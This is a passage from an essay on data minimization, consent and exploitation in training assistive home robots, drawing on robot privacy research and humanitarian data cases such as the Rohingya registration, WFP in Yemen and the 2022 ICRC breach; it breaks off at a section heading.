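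A company needs to test whether data is necessary for each purpose separately. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) points out that data may be necessary for one purpose and not for another, and that a company may then process it only for the first. A robot has to listen all day in case its user calls "stop," but this doesn't make a day of audio necessary for training.

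### The objection that nobody knows what will matter

Developers reply that they can't apply such a test because they learn which data matters only after training on it. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (2021) quotes writers who fear that minimization "would sacrifice considerable social benefit."

The history of robot datasets gives the objection some support. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *HABIT* that developers usually record robots working with nobody else in the scene. This protects privacy, but it gives robots no examples of how to respond to people, such as pausing for a reaching hand. When Song and colleagues compared such recordings with new ones that included a person, robots trained on the new ones did better, especially at avoiding collisions in a shared workspace.

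But developers can measure what they can't guess. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* proposes using a learning curve, which shows how performance changes as the dataset grows, to decide when to stop. Suppose a handover robot trained on n clips fails at a rate of

0.05 + 0.6/√n.

The robot fails 11 percent of the time after training on 100 clips, 8 percent after 400, 6.5 percent after 1,600 and 5.75 percent after 6,400. The last 4,800 clips reduce failures by only three quarters of a percentage point, so the provider would need a good reason to record them. The provider can also train the robot with and without sound, or with and without faces, and compare the results. The first few hundred clips can come from adults who can easily say no.

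A learning curve for average performance may flatten while the robot still fails people with unusual movements. The provider should therefore plot a separate curve for each group it means to serve. It may find that it needs more clips only from people with tremors.

Extra data can also do harm. The review *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that careful minimization often improves a model's performance and reduces storage and computing costs. In *Robots that Collaborate* (2026), developers mask the human partner in training images because the robot might otherwise rely on the person's clothing, skin color or body shape.

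Another problem with the objection is that the user bears the burden of the uncertainty. A company that records her bedroom because the footage might be useful asks her to give up privacy for certain in return for a possible gain, mostly to others. If the company later finds that it needs such footage, it can explain why and ask her then. It will have missed some rare events by waiting, but that loss seems acceptable.

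### Ninety hours in a month

A robot that is active for three hours a day can record 90 hours in 30 days. If the user or a helper corrects it 40 times a day, for 30 seconds each time, the corrections take up 20 minutes a day, or 10 hours a month. A provider that needs only the corrections can delete the other 80 hours. These figures are illustrative, but 30 seconds is probably an overestimate. For *FailPoint-X* (2026), a collection of human takeovers of a simulated robot arm, one operator made 2,823 attempts in 14 hours, or about 18 seconds each.

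The most basic step is to process images on the robot, so that by default no data leaves it. This often helps the user too. Meta's *Reimagining Independence* (2026) describes RAMMP, a University of Pittsburgh project to build a robotic wheelchair and arm. The team runs vision models on the device because a wheelchair can't wait for a network connection when a child darts across the pavement. Local processing is enough for a provider that only wants to run the robot, but one that wants to train a shared model needs data from users, so it will look for something less revealing than video to send.

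Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, used 120 simulated household scenes to test what three kinds of map reveal when a robot might export them in place of images. All three guided the robot equally well, but an attacker could match a slightly altered map to the right scene between 53 and 97 percent of the time, depending on the kind of map. More abstract maps were not always safer, and the safety ranking changed when Xu and Ayday repeated the test on other simulated houses.

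When the robot exported a target region instead of the name of the object it was fetching, the attacker's score for guessing the object fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.077, and the robot still succeeded 99.5 percent of the time. Simplifying the shapes of obstacles helped less and made collision checks slightly worse. The attacker never had to match maps from two separate visits to a real home, so the matching rates may be too high for that case. Still, a provider's assurance that no images leave the robot does not show that its exports are private.

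Event-triggered recording cuts the footage from 90 hours to 10. The robot continually overwrites a short buffer and saves it only when someone takes over or presses the emergency stop, so the clip includes the moments before the failure. The provider loses any failures that nobody noticed, as well as the successful handovers, which a model trained by imitation also needs. It can partly make up for this by counting the successes and saving a small random sample of them. The remaining ten hours are also likely to be the most embarrassing, because they include moments like spilled soup or a fork near the face, so intrusion probably falls by less than the 89 percent cut in footage.

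No-go zones help with the most intrusive recordings. The user marks the bathroom on the robot's map, and the robot keeps sensing there to avoid hitting her but saves nothing. If eight of the forty daily corrections happen in the bathroom, this removes another two hours of recordings. This is a serious loss for training, because washing and toileting are among the tasks for which developers have the least data. The zones also don't cover undressing in the living room, so she needs a button or spoken command to pause recording.

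Dropping the audio does little harm to training when the robot is learning to move its arm. If the user steers by voice, the robot can transcribe "a bit closer" on board and save the text without the recording. The provider then can't use the recordings to improve how the robot understands slurred speech, but that is a separate purpose and should require a separate request.

Short retention limits the damage from a leak and makes deletion simpler, but it prevents providers from reusing old clips when training methods improve. *HUI360* (2026), a dataset that a robot recorded in a public part of a building, let people withdraw, but finding them in the footage required facial recognition and a manual check of the matches. A home robot's provider can avoid searching for faces by labelling each clip with its household and session, and deleting by date.

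### Blurred faces and moving skeletons

Companies often offer to blur faces, but the standard method, Gaussian blurring, gives weak protection. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Blur* that an attacker can often reverse it as companies apply it in practice. Replacing faces with coarse blocks protected people better, and the images remained useful for several tasks.

Software can often identify people in video by their bodies even when their faces are hidden. In tests for *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026), recognition software identified people in 95 to 98 percent of unaltered videos and in 68 to 85 percent of blurred ones. When the researchers replaced only the face, face recognition mostly failed, but software that looked at the whole body still identified at least 95 percent. Masking the person out completely brought every rate below 9 percent, but it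 produced the lowest score for preserving the action. A dressing robot can't learn much from masked video because the mask hides both the person and the sleeve.

When the provider hides data also matters. In *Robots that Collaborate*, the developers mask images when they load them for training, so the model never learns from the person's appearance, but the developers still hold the originals. To protect the user, the robot would have to mask the images before storing them. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes a system that can conceal chosen content in live robot video, but the system can't yet follow rules about actions. For example, a user of a feeding robot might want it to hide anyone who is eating.

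Another option is to record depth images or a moving skeleton of joint positions instead of video. Depth images keep the shape of the sleeve but lose the skin and the face. A skeleton shows how far Marc can lift his elbow but not where the fabric has caught, so it is useful for predicting a person's movements but nearly useless for learning to handle cloth. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (2026), a review of such methods, criticizes many papers for reporting only how accurately the system recognizes actions. The papers that do test privacy usually try simple attacks that don't adapt to the defence, according to the review.

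The DREAM dataset shows how much data a project can leave out. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes recordings of 61 autistic children aged three to six at three sites in Romania. Thirty practised imitation, taking turns and following someone's gaze with a small humanoid robot, and the other 31 did the same exercises with a therapist. Three video cameras and two depth cameras captured 3,121 sessions, totalling 306 hours.

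The public release contains no video or audio. It gives each child's upper-body joint positions, head position and gaze direction, along with age in months, gender and initial autism assessment scores. The researchers dropped facial expressions because the software measured them unreliably, and withheld the children's performance in therapy because they had not yet published the clinical results. Other researchers can still use the release to study how children move and where they look, but not to teach a robot to read a smile or understand a child's speech, or to find out which exercises worked.

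This seems about the right compromise for a public dataset, and a generous one, since *QAMQOR*, a later dataset of robot therapy, lists several comparable collections that are restricted or available only on request. But the release also includes the date and time of each session, and only nine of the children were girls, so someone who knew when a particular girl attended could probably find her record and read her scores. Billing and colleagues cite a study in which autistic children's gestures differed systematically from other children's, so the skeletons reveal something about health even without a name. The license forbids commercial use but is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms, so a parent who changes their mind can't recall the copies.

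### Labellers and federated learning

Providers can also limit how many people see the data they do keep. iRobot's images leaked because outside workers had to label them, and software can now do part of that job. The RAMMP team uses one of Meta's vision models to outline objects in its training images automatically. People still have to check difficult cases, but they can work on the provider's own system, with downloads disabled and images cropped to the cup and the gripper. These restrictions slow the work, and some labels will be wrong because a person who sees only the crop may misjudge why the robot failed.

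Federated learning goes further and leaves the recordings where the robot made them. Each site k trains its own copy of the model on its n_k examples and sends back only the new parameters θ_k. A server combines them, in the simplest version as a weighted average,

θ = Σ (n_k / n) θ_k,

where n is the total number of examples, and returns the result to every site for another round.

Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) used simulated and real robots to compare federated learning with ordinary central training for models that turn images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, with eight sites, the strongest model succeeded 97.5 percent of the time with federated learning and 97.0 percent with central training. A smaller model, trained beforehand on much less robot data, succeeded only 75 percent of the time with federated learning, compared with 90 percent with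 central training.

On real robot arms, the method did much worse. With two sites it succeeded in 55.0 percent of trials, against 70.8 percent for central training, and with three sites in 43.3 percent, against 67.8 percent. The arms were all the same model, but people had calibrated and operated them differently, and the wrist positions at two sites differed by about 100 degrees. The federated robots usually reached the right cube but couldn't grip it firmly or stack it accurately. Homes of disabled people, with their wheelchair mounts and improvised controls, probably vary more than three laboratories do, and a loss of precision matters more when a robot is working near someone's mouth than when it is stacking cubes.

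Federated learning also doesn't guarantee secrecy. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates that sites exchange. According to the review of data minimization, lawyers are also unsure how federated learning relates to the legal principle of minimization. Even if they decided that it satisfies the principle, Marc's objection would remain, because he objected to the linen robot's purpose. If his robot trains a linen-folding model in his bedroom and sends off only the parameters, he is still contributing to a product he refused to help.

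### What a trained model retains

All these steps protect users before training, which matters because a trained model can reproduce individual recordings. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a common kind of robot model on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup. When they moved the cup to new positions, the model replayed one of the 30 recorded movements almost exactly instead of blending them. It did the same when shown a picture of a cat or a dog. The researchers expect less of this with much larger datasets. But an assistive robot may learn from only a handful of users, and a movement that one of them steered slowly with his head could remain in the model nearly intact.

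Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether an outsider can tell which demonstrations a developer used to train a model. They trained models on half of a set of simulated demonstrations, then gave them images and instructions from both halves and examined the movements they predicted. They scored each attack on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one widely used model, comparing a single predicted movement with the recorded one scored 0.92. Over a whole demonstration, the smoothness of the predicted movements alone scored 0.999. Smoothness worked poorly on a second model, but comparing the movements themselves still scored 0.97.

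The leak appeared early in training and grew as the robot became more competent, so stopping training sooner would protect people but leave the robot less competent. Adding noise to the robot's movements reduced the leak but sharply reduced the robot's success at the tasks. The best defence lowered the single-movement score to 0.72 and the robot's success rate from roughly 70 percent to 67 percent.

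The attack is less alarming than its accuracy suggests, because the attacker must already have images from the demonstration. Peng and colleagues also tested it only on the small datasets developers used to adapt models, not on data from the initial large-scale training. A user who kept a copy of her clip could use the same technique to check whether a company had trained on it after promising not to.

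*SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (2026) describes research showing that anyone who obtains a model personalized for one user can run it and infer that user's preferences from the robot's behavior. Providers should therefore keep each personalized model on the user's own robot.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) adjust selected parts of a robot model so that it gets worse at reproducing unwanted examples but behaves much as before on the rest. Simply pushing the model away from the unwanted examples cut its success at other tasks to 40 percent. Their method forgot equally well by their main measure and kept success at 78 percent.

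Compressing the model, as companies do to fit one onto a robot's own processor, undid some of the forgetting. Ranjan and Polyzou say their method is approximate and does not certify erasure. The method also needs examples of what to forget, so a company that has already deleted a user's clips can no longer use them to make the model unlearn her contribution.

Most of this work aims to correct robots rather than honor withdrawals. Ranjan and Polyzou's main example is a robot that grasps the red cup when someone asks for the blue one, and *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses unlearning to remove a recurring fault. Stopping a robot from making a mistake is not the same as removing every trace of Marc. To offer real withdrawal, a company could keep what it learns from users in a separate add-on to the model and discard the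 add-on when someone withdraws, though it would then have to rebuild it for everyone who stayed.

### Paid demonstrators, manikins and simulators

Necessity also depends on whether the provider could get the data elsewhere, and for most household tasks it can. The HABIT dataset contains 164 hours of people and robots working together on 60 tasks, such as sorting waste and packing boxes, all recorded at tables set up for the purpose. Zhou (2026), in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, reports that Chinese companies are mobilizing large numbers of people for such work. A provider that wants examples of a robot yielding to a human hand can hire people to help record them.

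Personal care is harder to stage, but for *OpenRoboCare*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded 21 occupational therapists, 19 of them final-year students, performing 15 care tasks on two hospital manikins. The tasks included giving a sponge bath, placing a bedpan, dressing, brushing hair and moving the manikin between bed and wheelchair with a hoist. Cameras, motion trackers, eye-tracking glasses and 44 pressure sensors on each manikin captured 19.8 hours of data over 315 sessions. The recordings show where therapists put their hands, how hard they press and what they look at first, in situations where filming a patient would be most intrusive.

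One of the manikins weighed 150 pounds but the other only 37, so lifting the lighter one teaches little about lifting an adult. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that manikins also lack "partial agency or resistance," and argue that they represent people who need full assistance. That is fair for some people with quadriplegia, but Marc can push his good arm through a sleeve, and a robot that treats him as a manikin will get in his way.

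Substitutes also carry privacy risks. *CRAB-H* (2026) notes that the therapists in OpenRoboCare's video remain identifiable even when labeled only by a code, although they could refuse to take part without losing any care. According to the Registry of Open Data on AWS, the public version has anonymized images and permits only academic and non-commercial use, so a company would have to commission its own recordings. Twenty hours with therapists would not be a large expense for a firm that can build a robot.

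China is organizing such practice on a larger scale. Xinhua's *Across China* describes a 9,600-square-metre training center for elder-care robots in Qingdao, where 45 companies have placed 210 products. Human trainers guide robots through grasping objects and turning switches, and the center logs every attempt. The account shows that companies can have robots practise these movements thousands of times without an older person in the room, although official coverage of a showcase project is not evidence that the robots learn well there.

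Simulation is cheaper still and can include falls that nobody would stage. NVIDIA reports that developers of AIREC, a Japanese care robot, used simulation to train it for some tasks. They used the movements of skilled caregivers to teach it to turn patients in bed, then tested it on mannequins before people, which is a sensible order for any developer. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee, who led both the caregiving simulator RCareWorld and the OpenRoboCare laboratory, says in *Simulation platform RCareWorld aims to advance research in caregiving robots* that developers still need continuous feedback from care recipients, caregivers and health professionals to know whether a robot will work in real homes.

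### What only users can supply

A nursing home near the Qingdao center gives an example of that feedback. A resident with a thick regional dialect told a smart bed, "I want to lean back for a bit." The bed was set up to respond to "raise the headrest" and did nothing. Technicians recorded the failure, and the manufacturer worked with a language-model company to rebuild the software. No trainer had thought of the resident's phrase, so it took a resident to reveal the problem. The developers could then have fixed it without months of bedroom audio by asking other dialect speakers to say the phrase in a quiet room.

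Data from users includes spasms and fatigue that nobody can imitate convincingly. A user with only two working muscles knows how they steer a robot with them, and users can say whether a robot's help feels rough or humiliating, which no sensor records. A robot's failures in a lived-in home are also hard to predict because they depend on rugs, pets and the user's habits.

Training a robot to fold hotel linen requires none of this data, since healthy adults can demonstrate the folding. To improve a dressing robot, the provider does need data from people like Marc, but much less than 90 hours a month. Marc could let a robot dress him in a few planned sessions, on good days and bad ones, while he wears a vest and his catheter bag is covered. To record failures that appear only at home, his robot could save the half minute around each correction and ask him that evening which clips it may send.

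## What humanitarian data collection teaches

Marc's provider can ask him each evening which clips to send because it has few users and knows where they live. Aid agencies collect data from millions of people, sometimes within days of a disaster. They are still a close comparison for assistive robots, because a refugee who gives her fingerprints to get food, like a woman who lets a camera into her bedroom to get help dressing, is handing sensitive data to an organization she can't do without. Aid agencies have also been collecting such data for more than twenty years, so their mistakes are much better documented than those of robot companies.

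### Why the Red Cross often does without consent

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps people in armed conflicts, publishes a handbook on data protection for aid agencies. The handbook's conditions for valid consent resemble those in European law, and it warns agencies that they often can't meet them. A family that has lost its home in a flood can't easily refuse an agency's questions when it needs a tent. If the agency needs the data to provide the tent, the ICRC advises it not to claim that the family consented. Complex technology is another reason to avoid relying on consent, because few people can judge the risks when several companies in several countries handle their data.

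The agency then needs a different legal basis. Registering flood victims for food may serve their vital interests, meaning it protects their lives, health or safety. An agency with a mandate under national or international law can often rely on the public interest. Under either basis, the agency must still explain what it is doing and let people object. If it relies on the public interest, the data must also be necessary, "rather than just convenient."

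This seems more honest than collecting signatures from people who can't refuse, and it makes the agency responsible for justifying what it collects. But a robot company would be wrong to read it as permission not to ask. The woman with the tremor has a vital interest in drinking water, which requires the robot to see the cup, but she has no such interest in a better warehouse gripper. European law is stricter still about health data. CartONG's *Legal bases for Data processing*, a guide from a French nonprofit that helps aid organizations manage information, explains that an organization can't invoke vital interest for such data if the person can consent. So even a provider that runs her robot's camera on another legal basis needs her consent to use the data for general training.

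The ICRC's rules on reuse are also strict. *Basic principles of data protection* (Marelli, 2024), a chapter of the handbook, gives the example of an agency that has collected data to provide food and shelter. The agency may use that data to plan medical services for displaced people, but it must aggregate or anonymize the data before using it to plan its own budget for the coming year. An aid agency can't operate without a budget, so budgeting is much closer to providing food and shelter than folding hotel linen is to dressing Marc.

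Marelli allows broad collection at the start of an emergency, when nobody knows what people will need. An agency might gather data in case damaged sanitation leads to disease, but it would have to delete the data once the danger had passed. Robot developers can't easily rely on this exception, because it depends on urgency and on the difficulty of finding displaced people again.

Whatever legal basis an agency chooses, the ICRC recommends a data protection impact assessment for risky projects. *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)* (Marelli, 2024) describes the steps. A team first maps what data the project will collect, who will see it, where it will go and how long the agency will keep it. The team consults the people affected, looks for threats and for weaknesses that would expose people to them, and rates each risk by its likelihood and severity. It then chooses safeguards, has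 a data protection expert review them, and updates the assessment when the project changes. If iRobot had mapped its data this way, it would have had to list the contractors in Venezuela, and somebody might have asked whether its testers knew about them.

Likelihood is the hardest part of a risk to assess, since aid agencies have few records of past incidents. Marelli advises them not to mistake missing evidence for low risk. If a harm would be severe and nobody can tell how likely it is, the agency should treat the risk as high. This advice suits robot providers, who have almost no record of what happens to footage from disabled people's homes. Taken to an extreme, it could block any project for which someone can imagine a disaster, but Marelli doesn't require agencies to examine every hypothetical risk in depth. A leak of bathroom pictures is more than hypothetical, since iRobot has already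 had one.

### Rohingya data sent to Myanmar

In June 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh began jointly registering Rohingya refugees, members of a mostly Muslim minority who had fled atrocities in Myanmar. The refugees gave fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and family details in return for a Smart Card, which they needed to get food and health care. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names between 2018 and 2021, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide whom to take back. Myanmar agreed to take back about 42,000 people.

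UNHCR maintained that its officers had asked refugees whether it could share their data with Myanmar, and that people who refused still got the card. Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 said they had thought the exercise was only for a headcount and access to aid. One of them later read his receipt, which was in English, and found that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing his data with Myanmar without asking him. The only man who remembered being asked said he had agreed because he needed the card and didn't think he could get it otherwise.

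Like the accounts of iRobot's testers, these interviews can't show how common the misunderstanding was. Of the 24 refugees, 21 were on the list of people Myanmar had approved for return, so they had particular reason to be upset. But UNHCR did not say how many people had refused, and in September 2018 one of its officials had told listeners to a Rohingya radio program that the card was not associated with repatriation. UNHCR also acknowledged that it had not carried out the full impact assessment its own policy required.

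By mid-2021, Bangladesh had not forced any of the refugees to return, and UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm. But all 21 people on the approved list had fled their huts and hidden in other camps, which is surely a harm even if nobody came to take them back.

UNHCR said that it did not help draw up the lists, and that the data in them from 2019 onwards came from analog versions of what it had collected, such as non-digital thumbprint images. It had also put safeguards into its agreement with Bangladesh, but the data still reached the government the refugees had fled.

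A robot provider likewise has to consider where data might go next before sharing it with anyone. Suppose a public insurer pays for a man's robot and wants proof that he uses it. If the provider sends recordings and one shows him standing unaided, the insurer might pass it to the office that assesses his disability benefits. A contract can forbid this, but it is safer to send only the number of meals the robot has served. Human Rights Watch recommends that UNHCR collect data for services separately from data for repatriation, ideally with a strict firewall between the databases. A provider could separate care data from training data in the same way.

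### Biometrics and food in Yemen

In December 2018 the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, discovered that in Houthi-controlled parts of Yemen, food was being diverted through a local partner connected to the authorities. It wanted to register recipients by their irises, fingerprints or faces to check who got the food. According to *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (El Yaakoubi and Barrington, 2019), in April Houthi leaders asked the agency to stop after realizing that the system would bypass their supervision. They wanted a Yemeni agency to run the registration and argued that WFP's control of the data broke Yemeni law. A Houthi leader said they had offered alternatives, including distribution cards and cash.

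In June 2019 the World Food Programme (WFP) suspended food aid to 850,000 people in Sana'a, Yemen's capital, but kept its nutrition programs for malnourished children and for pregnant and nursing mothers. WFP called the suspension a last resort and offered to resume aid once the authorities accepted independent identification of recipients and biometric registration.

The two sides reached a deal in August. UN News' *UN food aid to Yemen will fully resume after two-month break* (2019) reports that WFP would register nine million people but feed people in Sana'a before registering them. Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen* reports that the system was still not running in Houthi areas eight months after the suspension began. WFP was nevertheless feeding more than 12 million Yemenis a month, many of them in those areas.

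WFP had good reason to distrust the Houthis, and hungry families had the most to gain from stopping the theft. But the people of Sana'a lost their food because WFP and the Houthis couldn't agree on who would control the data, not because they had refused to give their fingerprints. In the months after the deal, WFP showed that it could deliver food without the system, but not that it could prevent theft.

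Users of assistive robots can lose help because of a dispute in which they have no say, although providers usually think of refusal as something users do. A care home may reject a provider's new data terms, or a hospital may insist on storing the recordings itself. If the provider then switches off the robots, residents who never refused anything will miss their meals. The provider's promise of continued service should therefore cover disputes with the institutions that buy its robots as well as refusals by users.

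### Palantir and the World Food Programme

In 2017 the World Food Programme (WFP) started a pilot project with Palantir, an American data-analysis company that works for the US military, intelligence agencies and immigration enforcement. Two years later it announced a five-year partnership reported to be worth $45 million. WFP argued in *Palantir and WFP partner to help transform global humanitarian delivery* that even small efficiencies would save a great deal, since it helped some 90 million people in about 80 countries. According to Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics*, WFP said the pilot had already saved $30 million.

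WFP's technology chief assured reporters that there was "no data-sharing" with Palantir, as Common Dreams' *Breathtaking and Terrifying* (2019) reports. Privacy campaigners still objected, in Privacy International's *Palantir and the UN's World Food Programme are partnering*, that people would be very easy to re-identify from the kinds of data WFP handles, even without names, and that the data could be used to track whole communities' movements.

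The system has since grown. *Drop Palantir* (Global Digital Justice Forum, 2026), an open letter published by critics in September, says that software built on Palantir's platform is now used in most of WFP's logistics and supply-chain operations. It quotes a leaked internal audit from August 2025, which found that WFP had not "adequately addressed" key privacy concerns since the partnership began. The letter says the partnership was renewed for another five years in July 2026, but *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) described WFP in August as still preparing to renew. Kimery also reports that WFP had not resolved how it would leave the arrangement.

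According to Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership*, the system includes aggregate data about aid recipients. The group also relays a warning that organizations working with WFP may have had their data added without their informed consent. These criticisms come from opponents of the deal and are not evidence that Palantir has misused any recipient's data or trained its own products on it.

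The case still illustrates function creep, the gradual extension of a data system to uses its subjects did not agree to. This can happen without anyone planning it or breaking a promise. Each extension may look like a modest improvement, and by the time somebody objects, the organization can hardly operate without the supplier.

A robot provider could get into the same position by renting storage from an AI company for its fault reports. A year later it might use the company's software to label videos, and then let the company train on them in exchange for a discount. The provider should state a purpose and an end date in every such agreement, and make a new decision before extending it. It should also find out at the start whether it could change suppliers without interrupting anyone's care.

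### The 2022 Red Cross breach

On 18 January 2022 the ICRC discovered that intruders had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had collected the data, much of it to reunite families separated by war, disaster or migration. Some of the people were missing or in detention. The ICRC later reported that the attackers had entered 70 days earlier, on 9 November 2021, through a critical flaw that it had not yet patched. As of February 2022, the ICRC knew of no one who had published or traded the data.

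The ICRC first published its data protection handbook in 2017, so it must have known the risk before its systems were breached. It had to take the compromised systems offline, which disrupted the search for missing people. At the time, the Red Cross was reuniting an average of 12 missing people a day with their families. The breach exposed people's data and delayed the help they had shared it to get.

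If a provider keeps its training archive on the same servers that run its robots, a breach could force it to choose between leaving the intruders in place and switching off robots that bring people water. The provider should store the archive separately and make sure each robot can do its basic tasks without a connection.

A provider should also delete data it no longer needs. The African Mirror's *Data of 600,000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber attack* cites a 2021 audit that counted 63.8 million identities in SCOPE, WFP's system for managing aid recipients. WFP was actively managing about 20 million of them. Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* reports that the Gaza attack took place on 14 May 2026 and exposed names, ID numbers and locations. WFP says the attack did not affect SCOPE.

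### Humanitarian experimentation

In *Do No Harm* (2017), the researchers Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, Katja Lindskov Jacobsen and Sean Martin McDonald criticize what they call humanitarian experimentation. They distinguish managing the risks that aid work always involves from introducing new ones by trying out unproven technology. An aid agency can bring biometrics, computer models or cargo drones into an emergency and call this innovation, without the supervised testing a drug company must do before selling a new product. The people who bear the risk need the aid, so they have little power to object, and they can rarely sue if something goes wrong.

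Jacobsen had earlier studied the iris scanning of Afghan refugees, which UNHCR began in Pakistan in 2002. Refugees who went home received a cash grant, and the scans were meant to catch anyone who came back for a second one. By October 2003 UNHCR had scanned more than 200,000 people. A system like this compares each newcomer with everyone already in the database. If the scans of two strangers wrongly match with probability p, a newcomer's chance of at least one wrong match among N records is

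1 − (1 − p)^N.

With a hypothetical error rate of one in a million per comparison and 200,000 records, the chance of a false match is about 18 percent. The real error rate may have been far lower. But few organizations had used the technology on so many people, and a refugee whom the machine wrongly recognized could be denied a grant and have trouble proving that she had never received one.

Agencies answer that registration prevents fraud and helps them reach more people in need. During the Yemen dispute, the World Food Programme argued that biometric registration would let it find the hungriest people and make sure they got the food. It has also piloted an AI tool that looks for anomalies in registrations. In a review of its work in 2025, it described the tool as a way to protect resources for those who need them most.

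Some independent evidence supports this defense and shows that collecting too little data can also hurt people. The World Food Programme's *Summary report on the corporate emergency evaluation of WFP's response in Yemen* (2025), written by an outside team, found that outdated lists had left out newly displaced people while other households stayed on them for years without having to show that they still qualified. Disagreements over the sharing and control of data were among the obstacles to updating the lists. In late 2023, short of money and without an agreement, WFP paused general food aid in the north, which affected millions of people.

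But this is a better argument for registration than for biometrics. Fingerprints can expose invented names and people who claim twice, but they can't by themselves stop a partner from stealing food before it reaches a distribution point. They can also shut people out. Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen* quotes a warning that people may lose benefits if an agency can't collect biometrics where they live. Even a system that would eventually help everyone doesn't need to be tried first on people who would be seriously harmed if it failed.

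The critique applies to a company that lends unfinished robots to poorly funded care homes to find their faults, then sells the finished product mostly to wealthier customers. The residents may enjoy the robots, and the company may owe them something in return, but it is still experimenting on them. It should first test the robots on its own staff and on volunteers who have other sources of help. When it moves to a care home, it should tell residents they are part of a test, and someone outside the company should have the power to stop the test.

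### Where the comparison fails

Aid agencies collect most of their data to help the people who provide it, or others in the same crisis, though they also have interests of their own, such as pleasing donors. A company that collects data for general training wants to sell products to somebody else. It has less excuse for demanding data than WFP did in Yemen, because WFP was trying to protect recipients' food from theft, and training a warehouse gripper does not protect the disabled user who supplies the data.

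The companies also work on a smaller scale than humanitarian agencies. The ICRC accepts that an agency may be unable to ask each person for consent when it has to feed a displaced population quickly, but a provider that visits every home to install a robot can ask during the visit.

Robot users often have more legal protection than aid recipients. UN agencies are largely immune from the laws of the countries where they work and handle data under their own rules, which they enforce themselves. In France, Marc can complain to a regulator that can fine his provider, or he can sue the company. A Rohingya refugee has no comparable remedy against UNHCR. The difference is smaller in the United States, where health privacy rules often don't cover recordings from a home robot.

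Robot training footage also differs from the data aid agencies collect. A government can use names and fingerprints to find people, and an agency can use them to decide who gets food. Footage is much less likely to lead to persecution or hunger, and the provider doesn't need it to make decisions about the person filmed. But unlike an iris scan, footage can show someone being washed or reveal which relative was shouting in the next room. Aid agencies' rules for names and fingerprints therefore offer little guidance on nudity, visitors or carers, and a robot provider needs its own rules for these.

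### Connected prosthetic hands in Ukraine

An assistive device supplied in a war could combine the pressures of both settings. The nearest documented example is a motorized prosthetic hand that Esper Bionics, a company with Ukrainian founders, has supplied to people who lost limbs in the war in Ukraine, in some cases through donations. Sensors on the skin pick up signals from the remaining arm muscles, and software translates them into grips. The company has described an online platform that collects usage data to improve the hand's control over time.

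That is evidence that the hand adapts to its wearer, and perhaps that the data helps improve the product, but not that Esper Bionics uses wounded Ukrainians' data for general training or that anyone had to share data to get a hand. Using the data for general training is technically plausible because the same kind of hand can serve a person or a robot. The American company PSYONIC, for example, sells its Ability Hand to both amputees and robotics developers, though this doesn't show that data passes between the two markets.

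There is even less to report about devices supplied to people because they are poor. Charities and the ICRC's rehabilitation programs fit many people in poor countries with artificial limbs, but these are mostly simple mechanical devices that record nothing. This could change as motorized hands get cheaper. A charity that pays for them would be in a much better position than an injured soldier to negotiate over data. Before placing an order, it could require that every hand keep working offline and that the manufacturer ask each wearer separately about using their data for anything other than their own hand.

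## Exploitation and benefit-sharing

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, which is possible even when that person gains and consents. Someone who needs a prosthetic hand this month will probably accept whatever data terms come with it, whereas a charity that orders a thousand hands can bargain over the wearers' data. The terms can be unfair even if the person is glad to have accepted them.

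### Two hundred dollars for a tow

In *Exploitation in Clinical Research* (2014), the political philosopher Alan Wertheimer imagines a driver whose car is stuck in a snow bank on a country road late at night. A passer-by could pull it out in two minutes and offers to do so for $200. The driver sensibly agrees. Both people end up better off and nobody has lied or made a threat, yet most of us think the passer-by has behaved badly.

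The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) explains that someone can gain from a deal and still have a complaint, because they can be better off than they would have been with no deal but worse off than with a fair one.

It is harder to explain what makes a price unfair. Profiting from someone's vulnerability does not by itself make a price unfair, because doctors and plumbers routinely do so while charging fair prices. Neither does taking most of the gain. If a lost hiker who values his life at $1 million pays $1,000 for a bottle of water, he gets 99.9 percent of the gain, but few people would say he exploited the seller.

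Wertheimer defines a fair price as what the thing would fetch in a competitive market where neither side is under special pressure or lacks important information. Costs therefore affect what is fair, so a professional who patrols snowy roads all night and averages $20 an hour may fairly charge the same $200 that is outrageous from a passer-by.

Research ethicists often define exploitation by comparing what participants gain with the burdens and risks they bear. Dal-Ré, Rid and colleagues (2016), for example, say it occurs when investigators or sponsors give participants too little benefit in return. *Understanding Exploitation* argues that exploitation in research is not just a matter of excessive risk, so a company with perfect data security can still exploit users by paying them too little for the data it records.

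### How a discount can exploit

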